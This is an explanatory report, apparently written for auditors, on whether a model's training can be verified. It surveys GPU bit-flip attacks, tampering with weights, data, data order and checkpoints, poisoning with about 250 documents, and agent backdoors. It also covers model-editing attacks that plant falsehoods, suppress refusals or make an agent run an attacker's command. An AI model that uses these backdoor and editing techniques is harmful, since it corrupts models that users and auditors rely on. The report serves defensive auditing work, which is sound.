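| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 0.02% amounts to 1,042 fields, compared with roughly 333,000 in ordinary mode. The scan only read the fields and did not test whether the host could write to them. A zero may mean that the GPU is hiding a register or that there was never one at that position. Gu and colleagues could not determine what every visible field does, because NVIDIA does not publish the register specifications, and they call on the company to explain why these fields need to stay visible. The scan did not cover device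 memory, but they report that the firewall blocks host access to the protected region there.

They did find weaknesses in the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves most of the accompanying metadata unencrypted. A hostile host could alter that metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which they say may partially undermine the integrity of execution. This falls far short of letting the host set a chosen weight to a chosen value.

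The operator can't switch confidential mode off halfway through the job without losing the run. A new setting takes effect only after a GPU reset, and the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again.

The protection for a job on eight GPUs depends on the GPU generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Hopper mode that gives all eight to one confidential VM but leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts that traffic too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the weights are then protected on the CPU, in GPU memory and on every link between them. NVIDIA leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope on both generations. The firewall also does not stop someone with root inside the confidential VM.

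An auditor cannot normally tell from the server's boot registers which mode the GPU was in. The GPU signs its own attestation report, which has room for 64 measurements of items such as firmware and configuration, and a verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. The report does not include a hash of the weights. It can show that the GPU started in a state that locks the host out, but it does not show what the job inside did afterward.

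#### Developer-tools mode

NVIDIA also offers a developer-tools mode, which keeps the encryption but gives programmers access to performance counters. These count events inside the chip and help programmers find slow code. Someone watching them could also infer what the GPU is doing, so full confidential mode disables them. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2024), a GPU that starts in developer-tools mode is clearly identifiable and fails attestation. It probably fails because its configuration no longer matches the reference values for full protection, though the notes do not include a reason.

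The documented risk in this mode is information leaking out. Neither NVIDIA document suggests that the host can write to protected memory, and the 2024 release supported profiling but not debugging. Still, an auditor should treat the failed attestation as disqualifying, since the GPU is not in the state the prover claims. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation. In developer-tools mode, the GPU is marked ready automatically, so a job can finish without anyone having checked the attestation.

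### One bit is enough to wreck a model

A harmful write can be tiny because of how computers store fractions. The 16-bit format FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. For ordinary numbers, the value is

±2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has E = 14 and F = 0. Flipping a single bit has very different effects depending on its position:

| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
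|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

The last flip raises E from 14 to 30 and multiplies the weight by 65,536. Many training jobs use bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits. The same flip in bfloat16 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues measured the damage from single bit flips on five image-recognition models with FP16 weights. They made 50 attempts per model, each time flipping one bit of a different weight in GPU memory and recording the accuracy. In the worst attempt, a flip in the highest exponent bit reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. When the flip was in a fraction bit instead, ResNet50 still scored at least 80.24%.

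With one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of accuracy on average across the five models, and the researchers did not need to pick an important weight. These were finished models answering questions, but a model in training can respond differently because later updates may partly repair the damage.

### How a program without root can gain the same access

GPUHammer changed memory using Rowhammer rather than by writing through a BAR. Rowhammer is a hardware weakness in which rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells makes charge leak from neighbouring rows until bits there flip. The attacking program had only ordinary user rights and took turns on the GPU with the victim's program. An operator who already has root doesn't need Rowhammer, but it matters to a provenance claim because it can give operator-level access to someone the prover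 never trusted. Even an honest prover's statement about its run could then be false.

*GPUBreach* describes how a flipped bit can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in their own program's page table, which let the program rewrite its address translations and then read or change anything in GPU memory. They then corrupted data that the GPU driver trusts and obtained root on the host. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may access, was switched on.

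In one of their demonstrations, they altered a single branch instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and the model's accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The model's weights and the library file on disk were both still correct, so hashing them would not have detected the change.

NVIDIA recommends defending against this with error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which on these GPUs can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Enabling it slows the GPU somewhat and uses about 6% of its memory, and both earlier attacks assumed it was off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way of hammering that flips between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. With so many flips, some blocks have two or three at once. Three can cause ECC to "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting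 an error. The researchers used such errors to gain root with ECC enabled. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack on GPU memory then took less than two minutes.

| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | ECC during the attack | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | A flipped bit in another user's model |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | All GPU memory, then root on the host |
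| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On, for the root attack (A6000 only) | Root on the host |

Lin and colleagues also summarise two other 2026 attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which gained root with the IOMMU disabled.

All the affected cards are workstation models with GDDR6 memory. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080, and GPUThor found none on the cards it tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. The A100 and H100 use HBM, so these attacks are a more immediate concern for a small fine-tuning job on rented workstation cards than for a large run on server GPUs. But neither paper calls the other cards immune, since a failed attempt may only mean that the access pattern was wrong for that memory.

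### Crude damage and targeted changes

Randomly flipping an exponent bit during training would probably make the loss jump or fill the calculation with invalid numbers. The company would notice, go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose a few hours. This would be sabotage, but it would not produce a model that looks fine but isn't what the company says it is.

A targeted change is more worrying for an auditor. Model-editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT calculate changes to selected weights that make a model answer a particular question differently while leaving its other answers mostly the same. Researchers designed these methods to correct facts in finished models. In principle, an operator could calculate a similar change and write it into GPU memory during a run, for example to make the insurance model misstate one insurer's exclusions.

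This takes much more skill than flipping a bit. The operator must know the model's structure and current weights, and must change the right copies. In the arrangement described earlier, the program overwrites the working copy from the master copy after every step, so an edit to the working copy alone would last one step and have only a small effect on later weights, through that step's gradients.

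The operator also has to make the same edit on all eight GPUs to keep their copies of the model identical. Altenbernd and colleagues mention earlier work that recommends comparing checksums of the weights and optimizer state across copies to catch faulty hardware. That comparison would expose an edit on one GPU but not the same edit on all eight. Anyone with root could also interfere with the program that makes the comparison.

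### Does an edit survive the rest of training?

Whether an edit lasts depends on whether training on the remaining data counteracts it. The one-weight model from the previous section has a loss of (w − 3)²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1. If someone adds 1 to the weight, every later step multiplies the difference from an untouched run by 0.9. After ten steps, 35% of the edit remains, and after 44 steps, about 1% does.

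More generally, near a low point of the loss, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upwards around that point. In the toy model h is 1. If h is zero, these steps leave the edit in place. In a real model this could happen when an edit affects only questions that no remaining training record touches. Weight decay would still shrink the edit, but very slowly. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used for their largest model (a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and λ of 0.01), it would remove about 1.2% over 6,000 steps.

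Most of the experimental evidence comes from studies of silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares identical models trained on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for such faults. During pretraining, the loss stayed similar, but the weights drifted apart and converged to different solutions. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines performed about as well as those from healthy ones, but some runs had loss spikes, which in a few cases corrupted the weights completely.

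Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the matrix arithmetic of small language models. In a 1,000-step run, a fault lasting one step left the final loss at 4.30, the same as with no fault. A fault lasting nine steps left it at 4.35, and faults at every step left it at 7.38. In a related experiment, the weights diverged from the fault-free run in every case, even when the loss looked normal. A loss that recovers is therefore poor evidence that an alteration is gone from the weights.

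The optimizer's state can preserve damage even better than the weights do. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned off gradient clipping, a common safeguard that limits the size of updates, a single corrupted gradient drove v to infinity. AdamW divides by the square root of v, so the updates fell to zero and training froze. Later steps can't repair this, because each one keeps 99.9% of the old v, which leaves it infinite.

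*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the immediate and lasting effects of faults in different parts of a model. The faults that raised the loss most at first tended to fade. Faults in the queries and keys, intermediate results that determine which earlier words the model attends to, caused only modest changes when they occurred but left the largest difference at the end. This suggests that the loss curve may be an unreliable way to detect tampering, although the study tested random errors in calculations and did not alter the stored weights or optimizer state.

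Research on model editing comes closer to deliberate tampering. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested how well edits to finished models survived further training. Fine-tuning generally weakened the edits, but in four cases they held up about as well as before. In one test on GPT2-XL, an older language model, fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the success rate of 1,000 edits by 3.37 percentage points. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that in the same model, edited facts survived later fine-tuning less well than facts the model already knew.

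The company's job is a fine-tuning run, so an edit in its first few minutes would closely resemble these experiments. I expect many such edits to fade and some to last.

 

An edit at step 3,000 differs because the optimizer would still hold averages from the unedited weights and only half the steps would remain. None of these experiments changed stored weights partway through a run and tracked them to the end, so they do not show how often such an edit would survive.

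An operator can largely avoid the problem by waiting until training is nearly over. An edit made one minute before the end is followed by only three or four more updates, too few to undo much of it. At that point, editing the weights in GPU memory has almost the same effect as editing the saved checkpoint.

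## Can the training data be swapped after it has been hashed?

On an ordinary server, an operator can swap the data after it has been hashed, because the program that hashes a dataset and the program that trains on it usually read the disk separately, sometimes days apart. The swap requires no access to the training process or to GPU memory. The boot registers stay the same because the dataset isn't used to start the machine.

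### From storage to the GPU

One record in the insurance dataset is a customer's question about flood damage with the correct answer. It is part of a large file on a storage server that several training machines share. The training program memory-maps the file, so it addresses the file as if it were memory, and the operating system fetches each part from disk only when the program first needs it. A tokenizer turns the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. A data loader then picks records in random order and groups them into batches, and the program copies each batch to the GPU.

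The company normally hashes the file while it is in storage, before any of this happens. The data can differ from that hash at every later stage:

| Stage | What happens there | How the data can come to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | A server keeps the file | Someone replaces records after the hash |
| Memory-mapped file | The operating system reads parts of the file on demand | The file changes between one read and the next |
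| Tokenizer | Text becomes tokens, often in advance, in a second file | The second file does not match the hashed text |
| Data loader | Records go into batches in random order | The loader skips, repeats or reorders records |
| Batch | The program copies tokens to the GPU | The operator changes them in the program's memory |

Suppose a launch script hashes the dataset at nine in the morning, and the operator replaces 250 records at ten and restores the originals when the job ends. A hash taken before or after the job matches the declared value. If the host's IMA policy covers data files, IMA may record the dataset as it was when the training program opened it. But the program keeps reading the same open file for 30 hours, and on shared storage the change can be made from a different machine.

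### Hashing at load time

The simplest fix is to read the whole dataset into memory, hash that copy, and train from it without reading the disk again. On an ordinary host this adds little protection, because the operator can also change the program's memory. In a confidential VM, the CPU blocks the host from accessing that memory, so one hash at the start is enough for the whole job.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used this method for datasets that fit in memory. Hashing the inputs and outputs of one training run took 2.27 seconds out of more than six hours. Many datasets do not fit. The Pile, a well-known text collection for training language models, is over 800 GB, and the confidential VM used in the paper had 128 GB of memory. Popular libraries therefore memory-map datasets by default. In the paper, the BookCorpus dataset took up 2.74 GB of memory when fully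 loaded and 0.04 GB when mapped.

A mapped dataset stays on a disk that the host controls, so the host could change the file after it is hashed at the start and before training reads it. Bratus and colleagues demonstrated the same gap between check and use with their login program, where an instruction changed instead of a file.

### Hashing each record on use

PAL\*M, a framework for attesting facts about a model such as its training dataset, closes this gap by hashing each record when the job uses it. It assumes an adversary who controls the host, the disk, the network and the software that manages virtual machines. It also assumes that the CPU, the CPU's protection module and the GPU can be trusted. It does not cover denial of service, physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing.

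The training job runs inside a confidential VM with a GPU in confidential mode. When the job needs a record, the VM copies it from the untrusted disk into protected memory, hashes that copy and trains on it. The host can still change the file before the VM copies it, but the hash then covers the changed record.

When training ends, the VM also hashes the finished model, the tokenizer and the training configuration. The CPU signs a report that covers these hashes, the dataset's hash and a measurement of the VM's software, and the GPU's attestation accompanies the report. This is stronger than extending a TPM register with a dataset's hash, because anyone with root can do that, while here the verifier can identify the software that produced the hash.

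The VM needs a single hash for the whole dataset, even though it reads the records in random order. A chain like the one in a PCR would end at a different value for every shuffle. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore use a multiset hash. A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but the number of copies does. The definition is

MSH(M) = h(b₁)^n₁ × h(b₂)^n₂ × … (mod q)

M is the collection, b₁ and b₂ are different items in it, and n₁ and n₂ are how many times each occurs. The function h turns an item into a number, q is a large prime, and "mod q" means the remainder after division by q. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, and the VM can update the product one record at a time without storing earlier records.

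If the VM hashed only the records, the host could swap records 2 and 3 undetected when the VM requested them. The VM therefore hashes each record together with the number it requested. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) describes the general technique of representing an ordered list as a set of position-item pairs.

In a toy version with q = 97 and three records, the VM expects the numbers 5, 12 and 20 for records 1, 2 and 3.

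| What happens | Numbers multiplied | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The VM reads records 1, 2, 3 | 5 × 12 × 20 | 36 |
| The VM reads records 3, 1, 2 | 20 × 5 × 12 | 36 |
| The host alters record 2 | 5 × 13 × 20 | 39 |
| The host exchanges records 2 and 3 | 5 × 31 × 44 | 30 |
| The VM reads record 2 twice and never reads record 3 | 5 × 12 × 12 | 41 |

The auditor can compute 36 in advance from the declared dataset. With a prime this small, the host could easily find a false record that also gives 36, so the real system uses a 2,048-bit prime. Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that a host could slip in a wrong record unnoticed only by finding two different collections with the same multiset hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

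The method requires the job to read every record exactly once. A job that uses only part of its dataset can replace the multiset hash with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets the VM check each record against a single hash at the top. The work per record grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so each record in a dataset of 100 million needs about 27 hashes.

The declared hash may also be an ordinary hash of the file, which the auditor cannot compare with a product of this kind. In that case, the VM can read the dataset again and attest both hashes together.

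### The cost of measuring every record

The researchers built a prototype with Intel's version of confidential VMs, called TDX, and one NVIDIA H100. They measured the extra time as a share of each job's total time:

| Job | Dataset in memory | Memory-mapped dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models of about 4 to 8 billion weights | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing the same models on multiple-choice questions | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
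| Preprocessing a dataset | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Computing statistics about a dataset | 0.02% | 42.5% |

Their summary gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but one multiple-choice test reached 11.2% and a chat session reached 11.4%. The overhead for single prompts was much higher, at 46% to 66%, because the system had to hash an entire model to attest one answer. The comparison runs already used a confidential VM, so these figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

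Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the job does with it. That is little compared with the 311 milliseconds per record spent fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model, but substantial compared with the 4 milliseconds spent on preprocessing. If each of the insurance job's 6,000 steps used 64 records, hashing all 384,000 records would add about 15 minutes to the job's 30 hours. A version that uses elliptic-curve cryptography instead cut the hashing overhead by 47% in one test.

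The insurance job has eight GPUs, but the prototype had one. In principle, eight processes could each hash their share of the data and multiply the results together. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attestation of distributed training to future work, partly because one of the machines might be corrupt.

An operator with root inside the VM could change a record after the VM had hashed it, and the earlier hash would still match. The auditor therefore has to examine the VM's software as well as the dataset's hash.

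### The same records in a harmful order

A multiset hash has the same value whatever order the VM reads the records in, but the model does not come out the same. Take the one-weight model again, starting at 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, and train it on two records. Record A has its lowest loss when the weight is 3, and record B when it is 5. Training on A and then B gives 1.58, while B and then A gives 1.56. For two steps of plain gradient descent, the result is approximately

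w_end = w − η × (g_A + g_B) + η² × h_B × g_A

Here g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting weight, and h_B is the curvature of B's loss. The last term depends on the order because the first step moves the weight before the program computes the second gradient. With random order, these small terms mostly cancel over many steps, but an attacker can choose an order in which they add up.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker could seriously damage a model by changing only the order of its training data, without altering any record or label. The attacker trained a separate small model on the data as it passed, used it to estimate how hard each record was, and sorted the records accordingly. An image classifier that normally reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes, reached 78%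 to 80% when the attacker reordered whole batches. When the attacker moved individual images between batches, the classifier's highest accuracy was 26% to 31%, which it reached during the first pass through the data, before the reordering began. Moving individual articles reduced a news classifier's accuracy from 91% to as low as 57%, but reordering whole batches hardly affected it.

The researchers also used this method to plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They picked genuine records whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. The trigger then worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. A multiset hash will expose such an attack if it repeats or omits records, but reordering alone leaves the hash unchanged.

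Shumailov and colleagues list several places where such an attack could run, including the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the program that samples the data. An operator with root controls most of these. Few training programs would detect the attack, because most implementations do not check that the data order is random (*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization*, 2022).

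Later results on data order vary widely. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) placed 100 chosen images at the start of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and accuracy after five passes fell only from 95.9% to 95.0%, in a single run. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a model on modular arithmetic. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy, random shuffling led to 0.30%, and a hostile order prevented learning altogether. LeDoux argues that audits of a dataset's contents cannot detect this. These experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about how much an operator could do to a large language model by changing only the order of its data.

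PAL\*M stops the host from choosing the data order, because the sampler runs inside the VM and the host can only answer its requests. The prover could still influence the order, because it supplies the training configuration and could select a convenient random seed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the prover commit to the seed in advance and derive it from the dataset, which would remove most of that choice.

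### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

An operator may not need to swap much data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much data. This made 24 combinations, and they ran each three times, for a total of 72 models. The crude backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise.

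The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success in these experiments depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison.

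Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurance job. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records barely changed the number of poisoned records the attack needed.

The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They tried only a few simple behaviours. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly as training continued on clean data. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Anthropic adds that attackers are limited mainly by how hard it is to get their documents into a company's training data, but an operator with write access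 to the dataset can add them directly.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data survives later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean training to make them agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when given a trigger. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model (4 billion weights) did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest (0.6 billion) did so for 13.1%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

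That poison rate is far higher than the one in the 250-document study. When Hu and colleagues lowered it to 0.0005% of the data (2,500 documents) and used a rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in one training run. Planting hidden commands may therefore take many more poisoned documents than making a model produce gibberish.

Other evidence suggests that later training removes more of the poison from larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two teams planted different behaviours in models of different sizes, so neither result establishes what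 would happen in a much larger model.

Measuring a model's general quality is unlikely to help the auditor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on clean text follows an approximate power law in the share of corrupted data. They tested much larger shares than a backdoor needs, but if the law also holds for smaller shares, corrupting a few hundred of 100 million records would have a negligible effect on quality.

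### What a spot check can find

An auditor who cannot check every record might check a random sample. Suppose the operator has swapped 250 records in a dataset of 100 million. One randomly chosen record is a swapped one with probability 250 / 100,000,000, or 0.0000025. The chance that a sample of n records contains at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^n

| Records checked | Chance of finding at least one swapped record |
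|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 22% |
| 1.2 million | 95% |
| 1.8 million | 99% |

A check of 10,000 records would miss the swap 39 times out of 40. Choi and colleagues consider it nearly certain that any check that takes much less computation than the original training will miss a dataset that differs in only a few records. They accept this limit and aim to catch larger changes.

The share of the dataset that an auditor must check depends only on the number of swapped records. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of k swapped records, the auditor must check about 3/k of the dataset, which is 1.2% when k is 250. In a fine-tuning dataset of 384,000 records, that is about 4,600 records. The auditor of the insurance model could check that many, particularly if software compares each record's hash with the declared one. If a person has to read each record and judge whether it looks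 suspicious, checking 4,600 is a lot of work and checking 1.2 million is infeasible.

The sample also has to come from the records the job used. If the auditor samples the file on disk after the operator has restored the originals, no sample size will reveal the swap. A log of batches from the training program is no better if the operator can edit it. The auditor must keep the selection secret as well. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes checking a run by repeating random parts of it, and warns that someone who learns all the selected parts early can safely fabricate the rest.

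## Does a signed checkpoint show that training produced it?

A valid signature on a checkpoint shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that training produced the weights. An operator can edit the weights before anyone signs them, or edit an earlier checkpoint and let training continue from it, and the signature on the finished model will still be valid.

### From GPU memory to a signed file

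When the insurance job reaches step 6,000, the finished weights are in GPU memory. The training program copies them to ordinary memory and then to disk. A checkpoint that can restart training needs the 32-bit master weights (12 GB) and the optimizer's running averages (24 GB), so each of the job's six checkpoints is about 36 GB. Suppose the company tests the last one for a week and then converts its weights to a 16-bit format for customers, which leaves a 6 GB file. A signing program hashes that file and signs the hash.

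Root can normally write to any file on the server, so the operator can edit a checkpoint as soon as it is on disk. This is easier than editing weights in GPU memory because the file names each block of weights, doesn't change during the edit, and is one copy instead of eight. The edit doesn't change the boot registers because the file did not exist when the machine started. Even if IMA recorded the file's hash, the auditor would have no correct value to compare it with.

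Whether the signature exposes an edit depends on when the edit happens:

| Time of the edit | Signature check on the finished model | Is the file what the last training step produced? |
|---|---|---|
| After signing | Fails | No |
| Between writing and signing | Passes | No |
| In an earlier checkpoint, before training resumes | Passes | Yes, but from an altered starting point |

Signatures are designed to detect edits made after signing. If someone changes one weight in the published file, its hash no longer matches the signed one. This works only if the customer runs the check and whoever made the edit can't use the company's signing key to sign the altered file.

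If the operator edits the file before signing, the signing program hashes the altered weights and the check passes. The operator often has plenty of time to do this. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes hashing a model when it is ready for deployment. NVIDIA has built signing into its process for publishing models. In a prototype that OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, tried with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle, signing happens automatically during upload. In the insurance example, any of these would leave the file unsigned for a week.

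The company could have the training program sign each checkpoint as it writes it. This would remove the week between writing and signing, but the program runs on a machine the operator controls, so the operator could still alter the weights in memory just before they are signed. The customer's 16-bit file would also have a different hash from the signed 32-bit checkpoint, because the conversion changes the hash even if nobody has tampered with the weights. If the company hands over the checkpoint, the auditor could repeat the conversion and check that the result matches the customer's file.

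### Editing a checkpoint and training on

Suppose the job stops just after step 3,000. Long jobs stop for many ordinary reasons, and an operator can also stop one deliberately. The operator edits the saved checkpoint and restarts the job, which loads the edited file and runs 3,000 more genuine steps on the declared data. A signing program inside the job would correctly sign the final file as the output of the last training step, even though the second half of the run did not start from the weights that the first half produced.

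The edit then has to survive the remaining training steps. Edits to finished models often weaken under fine-tuning, as the experiments on GPT2-XL showed, though some last. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors trained into a model persisted through later safety training. This is only indirect evidence, because an edited backdoor may be more fragile than a trained one. An operator who is worried that the edit will fade can edit a later checkpoint, such as the one at step 5,000, when only 1,000 steps remain.

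The operator can also change the optimizer's state in a checkpoint and leave every weight alone. AdamW divides each update by the square root of v, its running average of squared gradients. If someone multiplies v by 100 for certain weights in the step-3,000 checkpoint, the next updates to those weights will be about ten times too small. Because v decays slowly, it will still be nearly six times too large at step 6,000 if the gradients stay about the same size, and the updates will be about 40% of their proper size. The model would therefore learn less in those weights from the second half of the data.

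This calculation shows what the update rule would do, but the effect on a real model would depend on which weights the operator chose. The experiments on hardware faults include a more extreme accidental case, in which v became infinite and training froze. Comparing the weights before and after the restart would reveal no difference, because the tampering is in the other 24 GB. Companies usually release models without the optimizer's state, so the signed file would not contain the altered numbers either.

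### What a model signature covers

OpenSSF has published a common format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature as a separate file that accompanies the model. This file lists the hash of every file in the bundle, which may include configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as well as weights. A digital signature covers the whole list. To verify the model, the recipient hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and checks the signature with the signer's public key.

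A company can sign with OMS using its own certificate system, a self-signed certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, a service that can tie a signature to an existing identity such as an email account. Anyone can put any name on a self-signed certificate, for example, so the recipient needs some independent reason to believe that the key or account belongs to the company.

If the dataset were added to the list, the signature would show only that the company published these weights and this dataset together. It would be equally valid if the company had never trained the weights on that dataset.

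Adoption of model signing is growing from a small base. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model it publishes to its NGC catalog. IBM signs models in its Granite family but still describes the feature as experimental.

Maruseac and colleagues want to extend the format with details such as training data sources and the hardware used. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a longer list of signed training claims: dataset versions and sampling policies, code commits, library versions, a hashed summary of the learning rate schedule and random seeds, the type of accelerator, and the start and end times. Each claim is tied to the hash of the model file, so nobody can move the claim to a different model.

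This would help the auditor of the insurance model, because the company would have to make specific statements about a specific file and could not later deny making them. But the company would still write the statements itself, and its signing program would sign false ones too. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about signed records of a model's origin, which identify the signer and reveal later changes but do not establish that the model is safe.

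### Changing a stored association

An operator with access to an unsigned checkpoint can use model-editing methods to make useful changes to it without a second training run. These methods rely on the finding that a language model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, act somewhat like a lookup table. A layer receives a list of numbers that represents, say, the name of an insurer, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights. The result helps later layers produce facts about that insurer.

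ROME first locates the association. It runs the model on a prompt, scrambles the subject's name so that the model gets the answer wrong, and then restores the original internal values one place at a time. If restoring a particular layer's values brings back the right answer, that layer probably helps recall the fact. These layers tend to be in the middle of the model.

ROME then changes one matrix in such a layer. In a simplified form, the change is

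W_new = W + d × kᵀ / (k · k)

W is the matrix, k is the list of numbers that represents the subject, and d is the change the editor wants in the layer's output. The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results, and kᵀ is k written as a row, so d × kᵀ is a matrix. This change shifts the layer's output for any input x by d × (k · x) / (k · k).

Suppose k is (1, 0) and d is (3, 0):

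| Input x | k · x | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| The target insurer, (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) |
| An unrelated subject, (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| A similar insurer, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1.8, 0) |

The target gets the full change, the unrelated subject gets none, and the similar insurer gets 60%. ROME's full formula uses statistics about typical inputs to reduce this spillover. MEMIT, a later method, can edit thousands of facts at once. Both methods need to run the model to collect these statistics, but neither needs a training run on a new dataset.

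Security researchers soon tried direct editing as an attack. In 2022, Hong and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing the weights, without poisoned data or retraining. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open language model, repeat a chosen falsehood. Mithril uploaded the edited model, PoisonGPT, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The company later built AICert. Millet's *AICert v1.0* presents it as a way to bind a trained model's weights to hashes of its training inputs.

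### What recent edits can do

Edits that plant one false fact are fairly limited. Researchers have since planted backdoors that work across many prompts, and have made the editing much easier.

Safety training initially hindered attackers, because an edited model would begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse partway through. *DualEdit* (2025) overcame this by promoting compliant answers and suppressing refusals in the same edit. It significantly raised the attack success rate on several open models while preserving their general abilities.

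In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published Lazarus. The method repurposes a few neurons that have little effect on ordinary inputs, so that an AI agent issues an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the core idea in February 2026. The basic version needs no gradient training. An optional refinement trains only the edited weights for a few hundred gradient steps, which is still far less work than fine-tuning.

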